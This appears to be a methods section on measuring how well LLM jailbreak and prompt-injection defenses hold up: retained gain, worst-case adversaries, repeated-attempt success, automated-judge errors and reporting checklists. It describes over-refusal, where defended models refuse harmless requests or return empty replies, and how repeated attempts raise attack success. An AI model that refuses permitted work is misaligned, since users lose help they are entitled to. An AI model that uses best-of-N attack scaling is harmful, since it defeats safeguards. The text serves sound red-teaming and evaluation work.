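Retained gain is a defense's improvement against a held-out adversary divided by its improvement against its co-trained adversary. Suppose defense training lowers the co-trained adversary's success rate from 90% to 2% and the held-out adversary's from 85% to 45%. The improvements are 88 and 40 percentage points, so the retained gain is 40/88, or about 45%.

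The calculation requires both adversaries' undefended success rates. If the held-out adversary had also succeeded 45% of the time before the training, the training would not have reduced its success rate at all. If the co-trained adversary had succeeded only 10% of the time before the training, its final 2% would mostly reflect its own weakness.

When no undefended version exists to serve as a baseline, testing a second defender can partly make up for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ready-made filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The filter with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91% of the public prompts but only 34% of the new ones. Another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.3 points on the new prompts, which suggests that harder prompts alone don't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's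 drop.

A defender's retained gain can differ greatly between held-out attacks. For R2D2, which was trained against GCG, it was 91% for AutoDAN and 82% for human-written jailbreaks, but 17% for PAIR and 9% for TAP. These figures use Zephyr as the undefended model, so they partly reflect R2D2's greater tendency to refuse plain harmful requests.

The ratio can mislead. If the failure rate against a held-out adversary starts at 30%, it can fall by at most 30 points, so even a perfect defense would retain only 34% of an 88-point gain against the co-trained adversary. A poor defense can also have a high ratio. If it lowers the failure rate from 90% to 80% against the co-trained adversary and from 85% to 76% against the held-out one, it retains 90% of its gain but still fails most of the time. When the gain against the co-trained adversary is only a point or two, chance can produce almost any ratio.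 A report should therefore give all four rates beside the ratio.

### The mean and the worst case

Suppose five held-out adversaries succeed 2%, 3%, 1%, 4% and 60% of the time. The mean is 14%, which is the expected success rate of an opponent who picks one of the five at random. A real opponent can notice that the fifth works and keep using it, and so succeed 60% of the time. An opponent who tries all five on every target would succeed on between 60% and 70% of targets, depending on how much the successes overlap.

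*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) measured this gap for 16 hardened image classifiers, using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The classifiers did reasonably well on average, but every one did worse than random guessing against the attack it handled worst. *Auto-ART*, a 2026 review, still ranks this gap first among the open problems in adversarial robustness.

A defender may do badly on its worst attack because no current defender resists that attack. To check, Dai and colleagues divide the defender's accuracy on each attack by the accuracy of the best model they have against that attack. If the defender is right 40% of the time and the best model 50%, the attack is hard for every model. If the best model is right 95% of the time, the defender has a weakness that its developers could probably fix. The ratio can't replace the raw accuracy, because an opponent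 benefits from the defender's errors in both cases.

An average score can hide many harmful replies. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) tested a jailbreak defense on 33 models and scored each reply for harm from 0 to 10. The defense moved the most common score from 10 to 2, but 26.9% of replies still scored 8 or higher.

### Counting attempts and counting adversaries

Suppose an adversary makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If its true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

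The usual formula for a margin of error fails here because it relies on variation in the results, so with no successes it gives a margin of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found that Wilson intervals and Jeffreys intervals, a Bayesian type, worked best for simulated yes-or-no data.

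A clean result, meaning one with no failures, is stronger evidence of safety when the tester would otherwise expect failures more often. Kaur imagines using 520 prompts to distinguish a riskier model from a safer one that fails half as often. A clean result multiplies the odds that the tested model is the safer one by almost 14 if the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

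A strong adversary can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose its attack campaigns would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. But if the adversary would succeed equally often against both models, its failure is no evidence. This includes an adversary whose training failed, since it would lose to both.

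The 1% bound also applies only to the adversary that made the 300 attempts. Suppose one in five adversaries trained independently by the same method would beat the defender. If the tester trains five, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The tester needs 14 to bring this chance below 5%. Running more attempts with the first five doesn't help, because it doesn't test any new adversaries.

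The table shows what the tester can conclude when every adversary fails.

| Independently trained adversaries, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the share that would succeed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |

Czempin and Gleave used three adversaries per defender, and Gleave and colleagues used five. These were enough to reveal weaknesses, but if every adversary had failed, that would have been weak evidence of robustness. Even 59 failures would be little evidence of how a defender would perform against adversaries trained by a different method.

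Ordinary benchmarks have a similar problem, because a score on one set of questions is an uncertain guide to performance on similar questions. In a 2026 report, NIST, the US standards agency, addresses this with mixed models, which separate the sources of variation in scores. A tester with enough adversaries could use the same method to separate differences between adversaries from chance differences between attempts.

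### Repeated attempts

An adversary that succeeds with probability p on each attempt succeeds at least once in K independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

They also tested repetition without any jailbreak. When they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none of their judges counted a reply as harmful. When they sent each request 100 times, a language-model judge found at least one harmful reply for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic, so this result may overstate the real danger.

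The formula assumes that every target is equally hard, which is rarely true. VentureBeat reports prompt-injection results from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If all targets had been equally hard, eight independent attempts would have reached 79%. Some targets were probably much harder than others. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never succeeded in 200 attempts.

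Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for these differences by giving each target its own success probability. They assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. A tester can then make n attempts per target and predict the result of a larger number, N:

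success within N = 1 − (1 − success within n) × (n/N)^α.

The tester estimates α from the first n attempts, and α is small when many targets are nearly immune. For example, if 60% of targets fail within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% will fail within 1,000.

With 100 attempts per target, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treated each target's observed rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. The simpler method underestimates the risk because it assumes that any target that withstands 100 attempts can never be broken.

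The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but better within 15 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score used the best of 392 replies to each request, while the second used only one reply.

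Feng and colleagues' prediction assumes that the adversary doesn't learn from failed attempts, so an adaptive adversary may do better than predicted. Related methods in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) use a small sample of requests to estimate the risk from many more. They work best when future requests resemble the sample, but an adversary can choose requests that don't.

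### Errors by automated judges

Automated judges make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a judge recognizes a share T of real successes and wrongly flags a share F of failed attacks. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate will average

T × a + F × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Attacks on each system succeed 50% of the time, and the judge labels about 80% of the replies from each correctly. But it flags 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The measured attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%.

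A judge that misses successful attacks can make a vulnerable defender look safe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of harmful replies, but three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%. With the worst of these, a true attack success rate of 40% would be measured as 2.4%, plus any false alarms.

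False alarms matter more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, 90 failed attempts will produce at least one false success about 60% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several attacks, including one that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

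The same paper concludes that judges do little better than chance on replies to attacks. However, its human labelers saw only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful, which probably made the sample unusually difficult. Using several judges didn't reliably solve this, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

A crude judge can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword check and 2.7% according to a language-model judge. The keyword check counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

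If the tester knows T and F, the corrected rate is (measured rate − F)/(T − F). For the second system above, this is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a sample that people have also labeled, and includes the uncertainty from that sample in the final interval.

A tester should label a sample of replies to each adversary from both the undefended and the defended model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge makes the same errors on different models, and *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that errors depended mainly on the type of attack. Defense training can change how a model writes, which can change how often the judge is wrong.

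### Refusal and lost ability

A model that refuses everything never gives a harmful reply, so always refusing can be an equilibrium of co-training. Tests that use only ordinary requests can easily miss over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports a jailbreak defense that refused 0.74% of requests on standard benchmarks but 15.56% on XSTest, whose harmless requests look dangerous. The undefended model already refused 12.22% of those, so the defense added about 3 percentage points.

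False refusals can be much more common. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety training led two models to resist more than 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%. The paper's explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse others that it processes similarly.

Two models can get the same safety score in different ways. In its own tests, the security company Reco found nearly identical scores for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 returned an empty reply 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Empty replies are safe, but they don't help a user whose legitimate task includes a malicious document.

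A developer's system may also pass a difficult request to another model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed about 8% of the tasks in one set of general tests to Opus 4.8. The testing company Vals AI therefore published two scores for Fable 5, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A robustness report should also report these cases separately, so that readers know which model resisted the attack.

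Defense training can also lower attack success by making an AI agent less capable. Suppose an attack persuades the agent half the time, and the agent can complete 80% of the tasks it attempts. The attack then succeeds 40% of the time. If defense training cuts the agent's completion rate to 40%, attack success falls to 20%, even though the agent is just as easy to persuade. Testers can detect this by giving the agent harmless tasks of similar difficulty, and by recording when it tries to follow the attacker's instructions but fails.

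### What to report

Published results often lack the information needed for these checks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Official guidance doesn't always help, since the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing from its scope.

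A report on a defense should include:

- the exact version of the defender and any filters around it
- each adversary's origin, access, compute and number of attempts, with limits that the tester set in advance
- what counts as a success, and whether one trial is a reply, a conversation or a whole campaign
- the co-trained and held-out adversaries' success rates before and after the defense training, with the retained gain
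- a separate result and confidence interval for every adversary, with the worst result stated prominently
- the number of independently trained adversaries, including those that failed
- success rates at several numbers of attempts, compared with simply repeating the undisguised request
- the judge's error rates for each adversary, before and after the defense training
- refusals of harmless requests, empty replies, handoffs to other models and performance on ordinary tasks, also before and after

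### Warning signs of overfitting

Each of these signs can have another cause, so it is a reason for further testing rather than proof:

- A held-out adversary does much better than the co-trained one against the defender, although both did about equally well against the undefended model.
- The defender does well against adversaries from its own training run and badly against those from other runs, the pattern that joint-policy correlation measures.
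- The co-trained adversary's success rate keeps falling while results against a fixed panel stay flat or get worse.
- The defender blocks public attacks but not new ones of the same type.
- Old attacks fail when the tester replays them but work again after the adversary revises them.
- A small change in an attack's wording or position greatly increases its success rate.
- The defender refuses harmless requests that share words or formatting with the attacks in its training.
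- The only good results come from familiar benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on one of them no longer distinguishes a robust model from an overfitted one.
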